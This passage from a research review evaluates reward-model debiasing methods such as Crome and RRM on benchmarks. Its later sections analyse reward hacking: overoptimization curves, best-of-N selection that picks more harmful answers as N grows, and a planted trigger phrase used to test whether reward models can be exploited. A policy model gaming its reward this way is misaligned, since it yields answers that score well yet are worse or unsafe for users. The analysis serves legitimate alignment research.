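Every method in the table except DynaCF lowers accuracy on Normal, usually by only one or two points. The loss is probably real, because it occurred in all six models that Sun and colleagues tested, and Wang and colleagues measured it over five seeds with a standard error of 0.4 points. The cruder formatting correction lowers accuracy much more. Sun and colleagues explain that the average difference between formatted and plain answers overlaps with signals about content, so subtracting it removes those signals along with the formatting.

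A reward model can also develop a new bias while its Normal score barely changes. After the length correction, FsfairX scored 80.1% on Hard and only 59.6% on Easy, so it had begun to favour plainer answers. Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected model to choose preference data for a Gemma policy. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 55.3% to 60.6%, but its unadjusted win rate fell from 58.6% to 51.3%.

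Averages can also hide a large drop on one kind of prompt. RM-Bench includes safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. On these, patterning cut accuracy on Normal from 92.2% to 75.4%, even though it raised accuracy on Normal chat prompts by 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. Reducing the influence of long winning answers also weakened the training signal that favors helpful answers over needless refusals. In these pairs, the longer answer is also the better one, so a correction for length removes some of the signal about quality. Crome's CAN pairs may have lowered accuracy on Reasoning for a related reason.

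### Earlier evidence from image and text classifiers

Researchers had seen this trade-off in classifiers before they applied such methods to reward models. Training a classifier to be less sensitive to unimportant changes in its input can make it too invariant, meaning that it more often keeps the same output when the correct answer has changed.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this with handwritten digits. Other researchers had trained classifiers to ignore small changes to an image, assuming that such changes could not turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues altered about 25 pixels in each of 100 images and showed the results to human judges. For 55 of the images, at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit. On images that people now read as a different digit, an ordinary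 classifier matched the new label 80% of the time, while five classifiers that were more robust to small changes matched it only 27% to 58% of the time. All six scored 99% on unaltered digits, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

One classifier was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images after any change within a stated limit. On 50 images that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it was wrong to assume that these edits preserved the digit.

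They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Neutral pairs made by rewriting raise a similar difficulty, because a language model that could always distinguish a change of style from a change of quality would already be an excellent judge of quality. IQN pairs largely avoid this difficulty because they need no rewriting.

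In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the trade-off in language models. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on sentences with some words randomly replaced by synonyms, then attacked the models in two ways. A synonym attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer, while an antonym attack replaces a word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same.

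Their balanced method uses both kinds of edit. It pulls the model's internal representation of a sentence towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Training | BERT, synonym attacks | BERT, antonym attacks | RoBERTa, synonym attacks | RoBERTa, antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
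| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| Synonyms only | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Training on synonyms alone raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Training on both synonyms and antonyms protected against both attacks better than ordinary training did, but it lost much of the protection against synonym attacks that training on synonyms alone provided. The main results don't include training on antonyms alone, so they don't show whether adding synonyms made the antonym training more effective.

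The trade-off did not always appear. A milder form of adversarial training reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36.6% to 21.7% without raising the success rate of antonym attacks. Chen and colleagues also found no significant trade-off on this task when they added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, but they did find one on a duplicate-question task.

### How far these results apply to reward models

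The same mechanism should apply to reward models. A reward model trained to treat two answers of different quality as equal learns to ignore part of that difference, just as a classifier trained on bad synonyms learns to ignore meaning. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, for two reasons. Chen and colleagues chose synonyms from words with similar numerical representations, which produced substitutions such as "incessant" for "continued", and a current language model can write much better paraphrases. Also, replacing one word with its opposite can reverse a sentence's correct label, whereas an answer often becomes only slightly better or worse.

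DynaCF shows that a reward model can become both less biased towards style and better at judging content. It does so by making better use of preferences that already reflect quality. Because it never labels an edited answer as equal to the original, its success does not prove that training on style-neutral pairs alone is safe.

The tests also differ in that RM-Bench averages over a fixed set of answers, while the attacks on classifiers search for inputs that produce a mistake. A policy in reinforcement learning also searches, for answers that the reward model scores highly. A loss of one or two points on Normal could matter little if the policy rarely produces the affected answers, or a lot if it finds a type of error that the reward model no longer penalises.

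## Does Crome's advantage hold with other models, data, rewriting models and budgets?

Crome's average score was higher than RRM's in every setting that Srivastava and colleagues tried, so its main result is unlikely to be specific to one base model or dataset. But its lead on RewardBench ranges from 1.1 to 5.5 points across base models, and the lead shrinks to 1.8 points with better preference data and to 1.6 on the harder RewardBench 2. The gains in Safety and Reasoning recur across base models, but the lead on Chat-Hard, the category that produced the IQN gain in the ablation, does not. All of these checks compare complete methods, so they cannot show which kind of pair is responsible for Crome's advantage.

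### Three base models and two ways of scoring

The main result, a 5.3-point lead over RRM, comes from a pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other base models and with Bradley-Terry scoring to test whether the lead depended on this setup. The table shows Crome's lead over RRM in percentage points. The RewardBench figures for Gemma 9B are means of three training runs, and the other base models had one run each.

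| Base model and type | RewardBench average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, pairwise | +5.30 | +0.42 | +1.25 | +12.44 | +7.12 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 9B, Bradley-Terry | +2.00 | −0.93 | −3.32 | +10.92 | +1.35 | +5.2 |
| Qwen 7B, pairwise | +1.11 | −0.84 | −3.07 | +6.96 | +1.40 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 7B, Bradley-Terry | +2.61 | −1.11 | −0.99 | +6.49 | +6.05 | +8.4 |
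| Gemma 2B, pairwise | +4.46 | −1.95 | +6.25 | +7.50 | +6.04 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Bradley-Terry | +5.50 | −2.23 | +4.28 | +9.93 | +10.03 | +5.4 |

Crome improves Safety by at least 6.5 points in all six settings. On a prompt about how to plan a kidnapping, for example, the ordinary model and RRM both ranked step-by-step instructions above a refusal, while Crome ranked the refusal higher. For the Gemma 9B Bradley-Terry model and the Qwen pairwise model, Crome leads RRM on average only because of Safety, and its scores in the other three categories average about one point below RRM's.

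On Chat-Hard, Crome beats RRM in three settings and loses in three. With Gemma 9B, it trails by 3.32 points in one setting and leads by 1.25 in the other. Variation between runs gives each difference a standard error of about 0.55 points, so the deficit is much better supported than the lead. Crome's two largest leads are on Gemma 2B, but its scores there are close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. The pairwise model scores exactly 50%, compared with 43.75% for RRM, and the Bradley-Terry model scores only 53.6%, compared with 49.3%.

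These mixed results don't contradict the ablation, because RRM also trains on ties between off-topic answers. Crome's Chat-Hard accuracy is 7 to 17 points higher than the ordinary reward model's in all six settings. But the ablation covered only one of the six, so we don't know how much IQN pairs contributed to the other five gains.

Crome leads RRM on reWordBench in all six settings. Its lead is most consistent on the edit that swaps the answer formats in mathematics problems, where it ranges from 14 to 25 points. This is good evidence that Crome relies less on that formatting cue. The results on jailbreak prompts vary much more. On one of them, Crome leads by 50 points with the pairwise Gemma 9B model but trails by 7 with the Bradley-Terry version.

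Part of Crome's lead on reWordBench comes from ranking more of the unedited answers correctly. Srivastava and colleagues also report what percentage of its original accuracy each model loses after the edits, using Wu and colleagues' averaging method. Among the pairwise Gemma 9B models, Crome loses 19.8%, RRM 21.5% and the ordinary model 21.8%. Crome is the most robust of the three by this measure, but only by about two percentage points.

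A closer fit to UltraFeedback doesn't explain Crome's advantage either. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the pairwise Crome model scores 74.0%, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary model and 75.2% for RRM. A model that ignores spurious attributes should lose a little accuracy here, because those attributes help predict preferences in data from the same source.

### A weaker rewriting model

Crome uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the attributes and rewrite the answers, so it might work only with a model that strong. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by using Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, for both steps.

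| Reward model | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 82.53 | 72.04 | 73.78 | 87.36 | 64.68 |
| Crome, Gemma as rewriter | 85.15 | 68.75 | 83.51 | 91.13 | 67.90 |
| Crome, Gemini as rewriter | 87.84 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 73.07 |

Crome still beats RRM with the weaker rewriter, but its lead falls from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.4 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the gains come from Crome's causal framework. But the lead shrank by at least half even though the framework stayed the same, so the rewriter's quality evidently matters a great deal.

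The rewriting may matter more than the choice of attributes. For 50 UltraFeedback prompts, Srivastava and colleagues had two newer language models compare the attribute lists written by Gemini and Gemma. On average, 3.7 of the five attributes matched by GPT-5.1's count and 3.5 by Gemini 3 Pro's. Since the lists are similar, Gemma's poorer results may come mainly from edits that are less accurate or more likely to change other attributes too. Having Gemma rewrite answers using Gemini's lists would test this, but Srivastava and colleagues do not report that combination.

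### Is the reward model just distilling Gemini?

Crome's training pairs might improve its accuracy only by passing on Gemini's judgments, a form of distillation (training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one has learned). To test this, Srivastava and colleagues had each rewriting model judge RewardBench directly and compared it with the reward model trained on its rewrites. The Crome scores here come from single runs.

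| Category | Gemini as judge | Crome with Gemini | Gemma as judge | Crome with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.58 | 97.49 | 93.85 | 97.21 |
| Chat-Hard | 69.08 | 72.70 | 66.45 | 68.75 |
| Safety | 86.28 | 86.96 | 86.08 | 83.51 |
| Reasoning | 90.91 | 94.55 | 85.45 | 91.13 |
| Average | 84.96 | 87.90 | 82.96 | 85.20 |

Each reward model outscores its teacher by two to three points. Srivastava and colleagues take this as proof that Crome does more than pass on the teacher's preferences. The result is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the reward model merely copies Gemini's judgments, including its mistakes.

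But a model trained for a task often beats a larger one that was not. *S2J* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scores 79.1% on RewardBench as an untuned judge, and that four versions tuned for judging score between 84.9% and 88.2%. Crome's reward model was trained on 60,000 human-style preference pairs as well as the rewrites, while Gemini judged without a rubric or special prompting. Gemini might have done better if it had first listed the attributes that matter, as it does when it makes Crome's pairs. An untuned judge can also reach Crome's score. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro at 88.2%.

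Crome's gain on Safety, where it has its largest lead over RRM, also looks much like distillation. The ordinary reward model scores about 77%, Gemini 86.3% and Crome 87.0%, so training on Gemini's rewrites brings the reward model up to roughly Gemini's level. When Gemma does the rewriting, the reward model scores 2.6 points below Gemma.

The more plausible version of the objection is that Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good reaches the reward model through the rewrites. The comparison with Gemini as judge cannot rule this out, and the weaker results with Gemma support it. A better control would train a reward model on ordinary pairs of answers labelled by Gemini, at the same cost as Crome's rewrites. If Crome still performed better, its advantage could be attributed to how it constructs its pairs.

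Some of Crome's lead over RRM may come from access to a stronger model, since Crome trains on Gemini's rewrites and RRM only moves existing answers between prompts. The ablation of neutral pairs largely avoids this problem because the quality-only and combined arms both train on Gemini's rewrites.

### Spending the same money on RRM

Crome costs more than RRM because of the rewriting. A training run costs about $300, and Srivastava and colleagues estimate that rewriting 600,000 answers adds about $120, assuming 500 tokens per answer at $0.40 per million output tokens. The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate counts only output tokens and Gemini is prompted to write out its reasoning before each new answer. Crome also uses a language model to list the attributes and check every rewrite.

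To match the budgets, they gave RRM 25% and then 50% more training data. RRM barely improved:

| Method and amount of data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| RRM, about 230,000 pairs | 82.53 | 63.92 |
| RRM, 25% more | 82.76 | 64.54 |
| RRM, 50% more | 82.55 | 64.53 |
| Crome, two-thirds as many pairs | 85.95 | 73.66 |

Crome beats the largest RRM run by 3.4 points on RewardBench and 9.1 on reWordBench with less than half as many pairs. A larger dataset or longer training therefore cannot explain its lead over RRM. (Dataset size remains a possible explanation for the gain from neutral pairs in the ablation.)

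Srivastava and colleagues describe RRM's extra data as standard preference data but do not say where it came from. If it came from further reshuffling of UltraFeedback, it contained few new judgements about quality, and a plateau would be unsurprising. RRM might have improved more with $120 worth of new answers labelled by Gemini.

### Better preference data

Crome's synthetic pairs might help only by making up for weaknesses in UltraFeedback, which is not the strongest preference dataset. Srivastava and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 20,000 random prompts from the Skywork preference data, which several high-scoring reward models have used. The averages below are new calculations from the published category scores.

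| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20,000 from UltraFeedback | 78.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 | 75.5 | 81.8 | not given |
| Ordinary, 20,000 from Skywork | 85.4 | 93.6 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| RRM, Skywork | 88.6 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 79.7 |
| Crome, Skywork | 90.4 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 81.6 |

Among the three models trained on Skywork data, Crome scores highest in every column, so its advantage does not depend entirely on UltraFeedback. But its average lead over RRM is 1.8 points, down from 5.3 with UltraFeedback, and its Safety lead falls from 12.4 points to 1.2, or about nine prompts. Higher scores, which leave less room for improvement, only partly explain the smaller Safety lead, because Crome cuts RRM's Safety errors by about half with UltraFeedback but by only about an eighth with Skywork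 data. Much of Crome's original Safety gain therefore probably came from supplying information that UltraFeedback lacked.

Changing only the data adds 6.6 points to the ordinary model, nearly four times Crome's lead over RRM here. A developer who can get better preference data should therefore probably use it before considering synthetic pairs.

The training data may also have overlapped with the test. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the first version of the data contained about 5,400 prompts that may match prompts in RewardBench, and that a second version removed most of them. Srivastava and colleagues do not state which version they used. If they used the first, their sample would contain roughly 1,350 of these prompts. The overlap may be harmless, since the Skywork developers' reward models scored higher after these prompts were removed. But it could favour Crome over RRM, because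 Crome adds several new answers to each training prompt.

### Replacing quality attributes with style

The benefit of contrasting rewrites seems to depend on which attributes they change. The control described earlier, in which Srivastava and colleagues varied style attributes such as formatting and fluency, scored well below full Crome.

The size of the fall is hard to read from their chart. Its axis is labelled as accuracy relative to the ordinary reward model, and the printed values average +4.6. These cannot be Crome's gains over the ordinary model, which average +6.6 in the main results. They are more likely to be Crome's lead over the control:

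| Category | Printed value | Crome minus ordinary model | Control minus ordinary model, if the printed value is Crome's lead over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Chat-Hard | +7.1 | +8.7 | +1.6 |
| Safety | +7.4 | +9.7 | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +4.6 | +8.5 | +3.9 |
| Average | +4.6 | +6.6 | +2.0 |

On this reading, the control scores about 83.2%, two points above the ordinary model and slightly above RRM. So the choice of attributes accounts for most of Crome's gain, but rewrites that vary style still help a little. This could be because fluency and formatting make responses to some prompts better, or because the control also included neutral pairs. Srivastava and colleagues do not specify whether it did.

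The control differs from Crome in two ways, because Crome's attributes concern quality and also vary from prompt to prompt. Testing a fixed list of quality attributes, such as accuracy, relevance and completeness, would separate the two effects. If the fixed list worked as well as the lists Gemini generates for each prompt, developers could skip generating them.

### When the right answer is shorter

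A more direct test of style uses RewardBench items whose correct answer is shorter than the incorrect one. Srivastava and colleagues also ran this test with larger minimum differences in length.

| Minimum gap | Items | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 83.1 |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 83.2 |
| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

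Crome leads RRM by about 15 points, and its accuracy holds steady as the gap widens, while the other two models get slightly worse. A model biased towards short answers would also do well on the length test, as some of the overcorrected models in the previous section did on similar items. The remaining items can be used to check for this bias. Crome ranks about 93% of them correctly, compared with about 91% for RRM and 92% for the ordinary model. These estimates come from category scores weighted by prompt count. For Crome, the scores imply about 2,675 correct rankings out of 2,985, and subtracting the 918 correct rankings in the length test leaves about 1,757 out of 1,880.

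These figures are rough because the Reasoning score weights mathematics and code equally, even though they have different numbers of prompts. Still, a strong bias towards brevity would have lowered Crome's accuracy on the remaining items well below the other models', and there is no sign of this.

However, the test may partly measure safety, because a correct refusal is often much shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with. Crome ranks 160 more of the 1,105 items correctly than RRM does, and its lead on Safety across the whole benchmark is about 92 prompts. If most of those prompts have short refusals as the correct answer, they account for more than half of the improvement. A breakdown by category would show how much of the gain comes from ordinary chat and code.

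### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a useful check because most of its prompts are new, whereas developers have been comparing reward models on the original RewardBench since 2024. Outside the Ties subset, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Subset | Prompts | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome | Crome minus RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
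| Factuality | 475 | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 | +9.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 | −5.6 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 | −4.4 |
| Safety | 450 | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 | +9.3 |
| Focus | 495 | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 | −1.2 |
| Ties | 102 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 | +2.0 |
| Average | 1,865 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 | +1.6 |

Crome's gains in Factuality and Safety amount to 45 and 42 prompts, so they are fairly well supported. The Factuality result is especially relevant to the method because many of Crome's training pairs contrast an accurate answer with an inaccurate one. RRM has no such pairs and scores below the ordinary model on Factuality.

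The Focus results resemble those on Chat-Hard. Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers in Focus by slightly altering the prompt, so the reward model has to detect that an answer doesn't quite fit. RRM improves on the ordinary model by 16.6 points and Crome by 15.4. Both methods use off-topic ties, and their similar gains on new prompts strengthen the case that off-topic pairs train a reward model to check an answer against its prompt.

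Crome scores lower than both RRM and the ordinary model in mathematics and precise instruction following. It trails RRM by only eight prompts in mathematics and nine in instruction following. If Crome and RRM disagreed on 40 prompts in each subset, the standard errors would be about 3.4 and 3.9 points, so neither deficit is clearly more than chance. The mathematics result is still a reason not to read Crome's 7-point lead in RewardBench Reasoning, which is two-thirds code, as a general improvement in judging mathematics. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of base model has an overwhelming effect on the mathematics subset, so extra preference pairs may have limited influence there.

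Crome scores 31.9%, not far above guessing, on precise instruction following, which covers requests such as answering without the letter "u". This may be because Gemini's attributes, such as clarity and completeness, rarely require checking an answer letter by letter. Off-topic ties are a less likely cause, because RRM also trains on them and beats the ordinary model here. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9% for a judge that applies learned rubrics when it compares answers, so higher scores are possible.

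Ties should be the subset most relevant to neutral pairs, because it tests whether a reward model gives equally correct answers similar scores. Crome's two-point lead on its 102 prompts is equivalent to only two prompts, though Srivastava and colleagues interpret it as better calibration. The Ties score also depends on ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one, so a model can improve without scoring correct answers more similarly.

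### No independent replication

No one appears to have independently replicated Crome or published a test of it on a base model released in 2026. All the evidence above comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who used base models from 2024.

Both small base models and reward models have improved since those experiments. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), Qwen3-4B scores 80.4% on RewardBench as a judge without additional training, close to the 81.2% of the ordinary Gemma 9B reward model that Crome was designed to improve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists five reward models with about 8 billion parameters that score between 89.4% and 93.6%, all above Crome's 87.8% with UltraFeedback. The Skywork experiment suggests that Crome's pairs would add less to models this strong, but would probably still help.

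## Do policies trained or selected with the combined reward model exploit it less?

Policies trained or selected with the combined reward model probably exploit it a little less, but they still exploit it. After DPO, the policy trained with Crome has a higher length-controlled win rate than policies trained with RRM or an ordinary reward model, but its answers are nearly as long as theirs. In a safety test, selecting from more answers leads to harmful ones being chosen more often under all three reward models, though the increase is slower under Crome.

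In all these tests, Srivastava and colleagues compare full Crome with an ordinary reward model, with RRM and, for DPO, with ODIN, a method that reduces the effect of length. Without policies trained or selected with the quality-only and neutral-only reward models, it is unknown whether combining the two kinds of pair produces a better policy than using either alone.

### What less exploitation would look like

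*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal definition of reward hacking. Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π and J*(π) the average true quality of its answers. A reward model is hackable if there are two policies for which

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

Training for a higher reward can then replace the better policy, π, with the worse one, π′. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) point out in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that a useful reward model is not hackable under this definition only if it ranks all policies in the same order as true quality. Almost every reward model is therefore hackable, so the practical concern is how hard a policy can be optimised before its answers get worse.

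Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters that stood in for human judges. It labelled the training data for smaller reward models, and the researchers optimised policies against those. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N selection it followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

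where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how fast the gains shrink. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. A reward model with a smaller β moves the peak further out, but the decline disappears only if β is zero.

The best evidence for Crome would therefore be that true quality keeps rising, or peaks later, as the policy is optimised harder. Most published tests are less informative because they compare two reward models at only a few levels of optimisation.

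### How the tests apply pressure

In best-of-N selection, a larger N gives the reward model more chances both to find a good answer and to pick a bad one that it overvalues. The KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 at N = 4 and 2.50 at N = 32.

Srivastava and colleagues stopped at N = 32, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. An N of 32 may be too small to reach the peak in the gold score. With α = 1 in the formula above, that peak would come at about N = 150 if β were 0.25 and at about N = 1,400 if β were 0.20, so a test that ended at 32 would miss the decline in both cases.

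Crome's pairwise model does not score answers individually, so Srivastava and colleagues compare the current best answer with the next one until they have gone through all N. Because the current best always appears first, any remaining position bias could affect the choice.

On-policy DPO trains the policy on answers it has just generated. In each of three rounds, Gemma-2-9B-IT generates four answers to every prompt, and the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest become the training pair. Over several rounds, the policy can drift towards whatever the reward model overvalues.

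### After DPO, answers are better for their length but still long

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare a policy's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons that the policy wins. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what that share would be if the two answers were equally long. These are the results from Srivastava and colleagues:

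| Reward model used for DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Raw minus length-controlled | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 77.7 | 25.3 | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5 | 38.5 | −3.0 | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 23.4 | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9 | 78.5 | 18.6 | 3,445 |

Crome leads RRM by 3.7 points on length-controlled win rate but trails it by 1.1 points on raw win rate, so less of Crome's raw win rate comes from length than RRM's does. However, Crome's answers are only 9% shorter than RRM's and 4% shorter than the ordinary model's, so it does little to curb long answers.

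The lead over RRM is also uncertain. If the two policies' results on each prompt were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The true standard error is probably lower, because some prompts are hard for every policy, but Srivastava and colleagues report no repeated DPO runs. The 7.5-point lead over the ordinary model is better supported.

The table also has no row for Gemma before DPO, so we can't tell how much the training lengthened or improved the answers.

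*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs. One is trained to track length and the other to score quality with as little correlation with length as possible. Only the quality output is used to train the policy. In the table above, ODIN's policy writes about half as much as the others and is the only one whose win rate rises when length is controlled. It also has the lowest win rate with or without that control, so a policy can avoid exploiting length and still write worse answers.

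### Crome's best-of-N lead stays at two to one

For the general best-of-N test, Srivastava and colleagues sampled answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts. GPT-4 then compared the answer Crome selected with the one another reward model selected. The columns for Crome's share exclude ties and were calculated for this report from the published percentages.

| N | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Tie | Crome's share of decided cases | Crome's share against RRM |
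|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 58.1 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 17.2 | 48.4 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| 32 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 67.4 |

Excluding ties, Crome wins about two-thirds of comparisons at every N. Its margin in percentage points grows with N only because there are fewer ties, probably because two reward models are less likely to choose the same answer from a larger set. If the other models' choices got worse faster than Crome's as N grew, Crome's share of the untied comparisons should rise, but it barely does.

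This is good evidence that Crome selects better answers by GPT-4's standards. It is weak evidence about reward hacking, because if increasing N made both models' choices worse at the same rate, a head-to-head comparison wouldn't show it.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so no AI judge was needed. They report that Crome led consistently across values of N up to 16. The lead is modest, since their chart covers accuracies only from about 85% to 89%. They don't give the individual values.

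### Harmful answers increase with N under every reward model

WildGuardTest contains harmful and benign prompts. Srivastava and colleagues again chose from Gemma's answers, then used a separate classifier to label those choices. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Lower is better in every column.

| N | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, RRM | Attack success, Crome | Benign prompts refused, ordinary | Benign prompts refused, RRM | Benign prompts refused, Crome |
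|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Attack success rises with N under all three reward models. It would fall if they reliably preferred safe answers, because a larger set is more likely to contain a safe answer for them to choose. At least on harmful prompts, this fits the definition of hacking, since the selected answers rank higher with the reward model but are less safe. Refusals of benign prompts also fall, so the reward models seem to favour complying over refusing in general.

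Attack success still rises with N under Crome, but more slowly. From N = 2 to N = 32, it rises by 9.4 points under the ordinary model and 7.2 under Crome, so Crome's increase is about a quarter smaller. Crome's rate at N = 32 is almost the same as the ordinary model's at N = 16, so its advantage is worth about one doubling of N. Attack success shows no sign of levelling off under either model. In the last doubling, it rises by 2.7 points under Crome and 2.8 under the ordinary model.

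Srivastava and colleagues describe the increase in refusals as below half a point. That is true at N = 32, but at N = 8 the refusal rate on benign prompts is 0.7 points higher for Crome's policy than for the ordinary model's, and 0.9 points higher than for RRM's. Some of the safety gain at N = 8 may come from refusing more often in general.

The gain may also come from only a few prompts. Srivastava and colleagues do not give the number of harmful prompts, but the rates at N = 2 match 114, 113 and 112 successful attacks out of 348 prompts. In a test of that size, the 2.7-point gap at N = 32 would amount to about nine prompts.

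Like Crome, RRM trains on ties between off-topic answers, but its attack success rate stays within half a point of the ordinary model's. Crome's advantage therefore more likely comes from its quality-changing pairs, which is consistent with their large effect on RewardBench Safety. Confirming this would require testing a policy selected with the quality-only model.

### RRM's policies, with and without ties

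Liu and colleagues, who also used Gemma-2-9B-IT as the policy, found much larger policy gains for RRM over an ordinary reward model than Srivastava and colleagues did. They ran MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades two-turn conversations out of 10, only on the DPO policies.

| Reward model and method | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
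| Ordinary, best of 8 | – | 36.9 | 50.1 | 3,072 |
| RRM, best of 8 | – | 47.7 | 53.2 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, best of 64 | – | 40.5 | 57.6 | 2,992 |
| RRM, best of 64 | – | 62.8 | 63.0 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 7.27 | 33.46 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 8.39 | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| RRM, DPO | 8.31 | 52.49 | 43.3 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 8.44 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 |

The best-of-N rows come closest in these experiments to a curve showing quality rising as the reward model chooses from more answers. Going from 8 answers to 64 raises RRM's length-controlled win rate by 15 points and the ordinary model's by less than 4. Neither model has passed its peak by this measure.

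The last row is the RRM ablation mentioned earlier, which removes the ties. It is the only published policy test that removes neutral pairs. Without the ties, the length-controlled win rate falls slightly, but the MT-Bench score rises by 0.13 and the length stays the same. These differences are too small to show whether the ties helped or hurt the policy. The result may not carry over to Crome, which lacks RRM's relevance pairs.

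The closest published substitute for a neutral-only policy comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It selected better answers than an ordinary reward model, even under stricter control for length. Training for consistency can therefore improve a policy without quality-changing pairs, but nobody has compared the size of this benefit with Crome's under the same conditions.

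The two sets of DPO results conflict. Policies trained with RRM give answers 29% shorter than those trained with the ordinary reward model in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but 6% longer in those by Srivastava and colleagues. ODIN beats the ordinary model by 15 length-controlled points in Liu and colleagues' experiments and loses by 11 in Srivastava and colleagues'. Srivastava and colleagues trained the reward models on less varied data, used a DPO learning rate 2.5 times as high and collected new answers over three rounds. Stronger optimisation may have given the policy more opportunity to exploit a length bonus among relevant answers, since off-topic ties do not directly penalise that bonus. Whatever the cause, rankings from a single DPO setup are not very dependable.

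Liu and colleagues also tested exploitation directly by planting a bias. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the reward model's training data. They then added the same phrase to the start of a random share p of Gemma's answers and selected the best of 8 or 64 answers.

A reward model that ignored the phrase would select it at the rate p. One that always favoured it would select it with probability

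1 − (1 − p)^N

If a policy uses the phrase in 5% of its answers, the chance that at least one of N samples contains it is 34% at N = 8 and 96% at N = 64. Sampling more answers can therefore make a rare phrase appear in almost every selected answer if the reward model favors it. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. The same test would suit Crome's separate arms well, because the experimenter knows exactly which feature is spurious and needs no judge.

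### AI judges may share the reward models' biases

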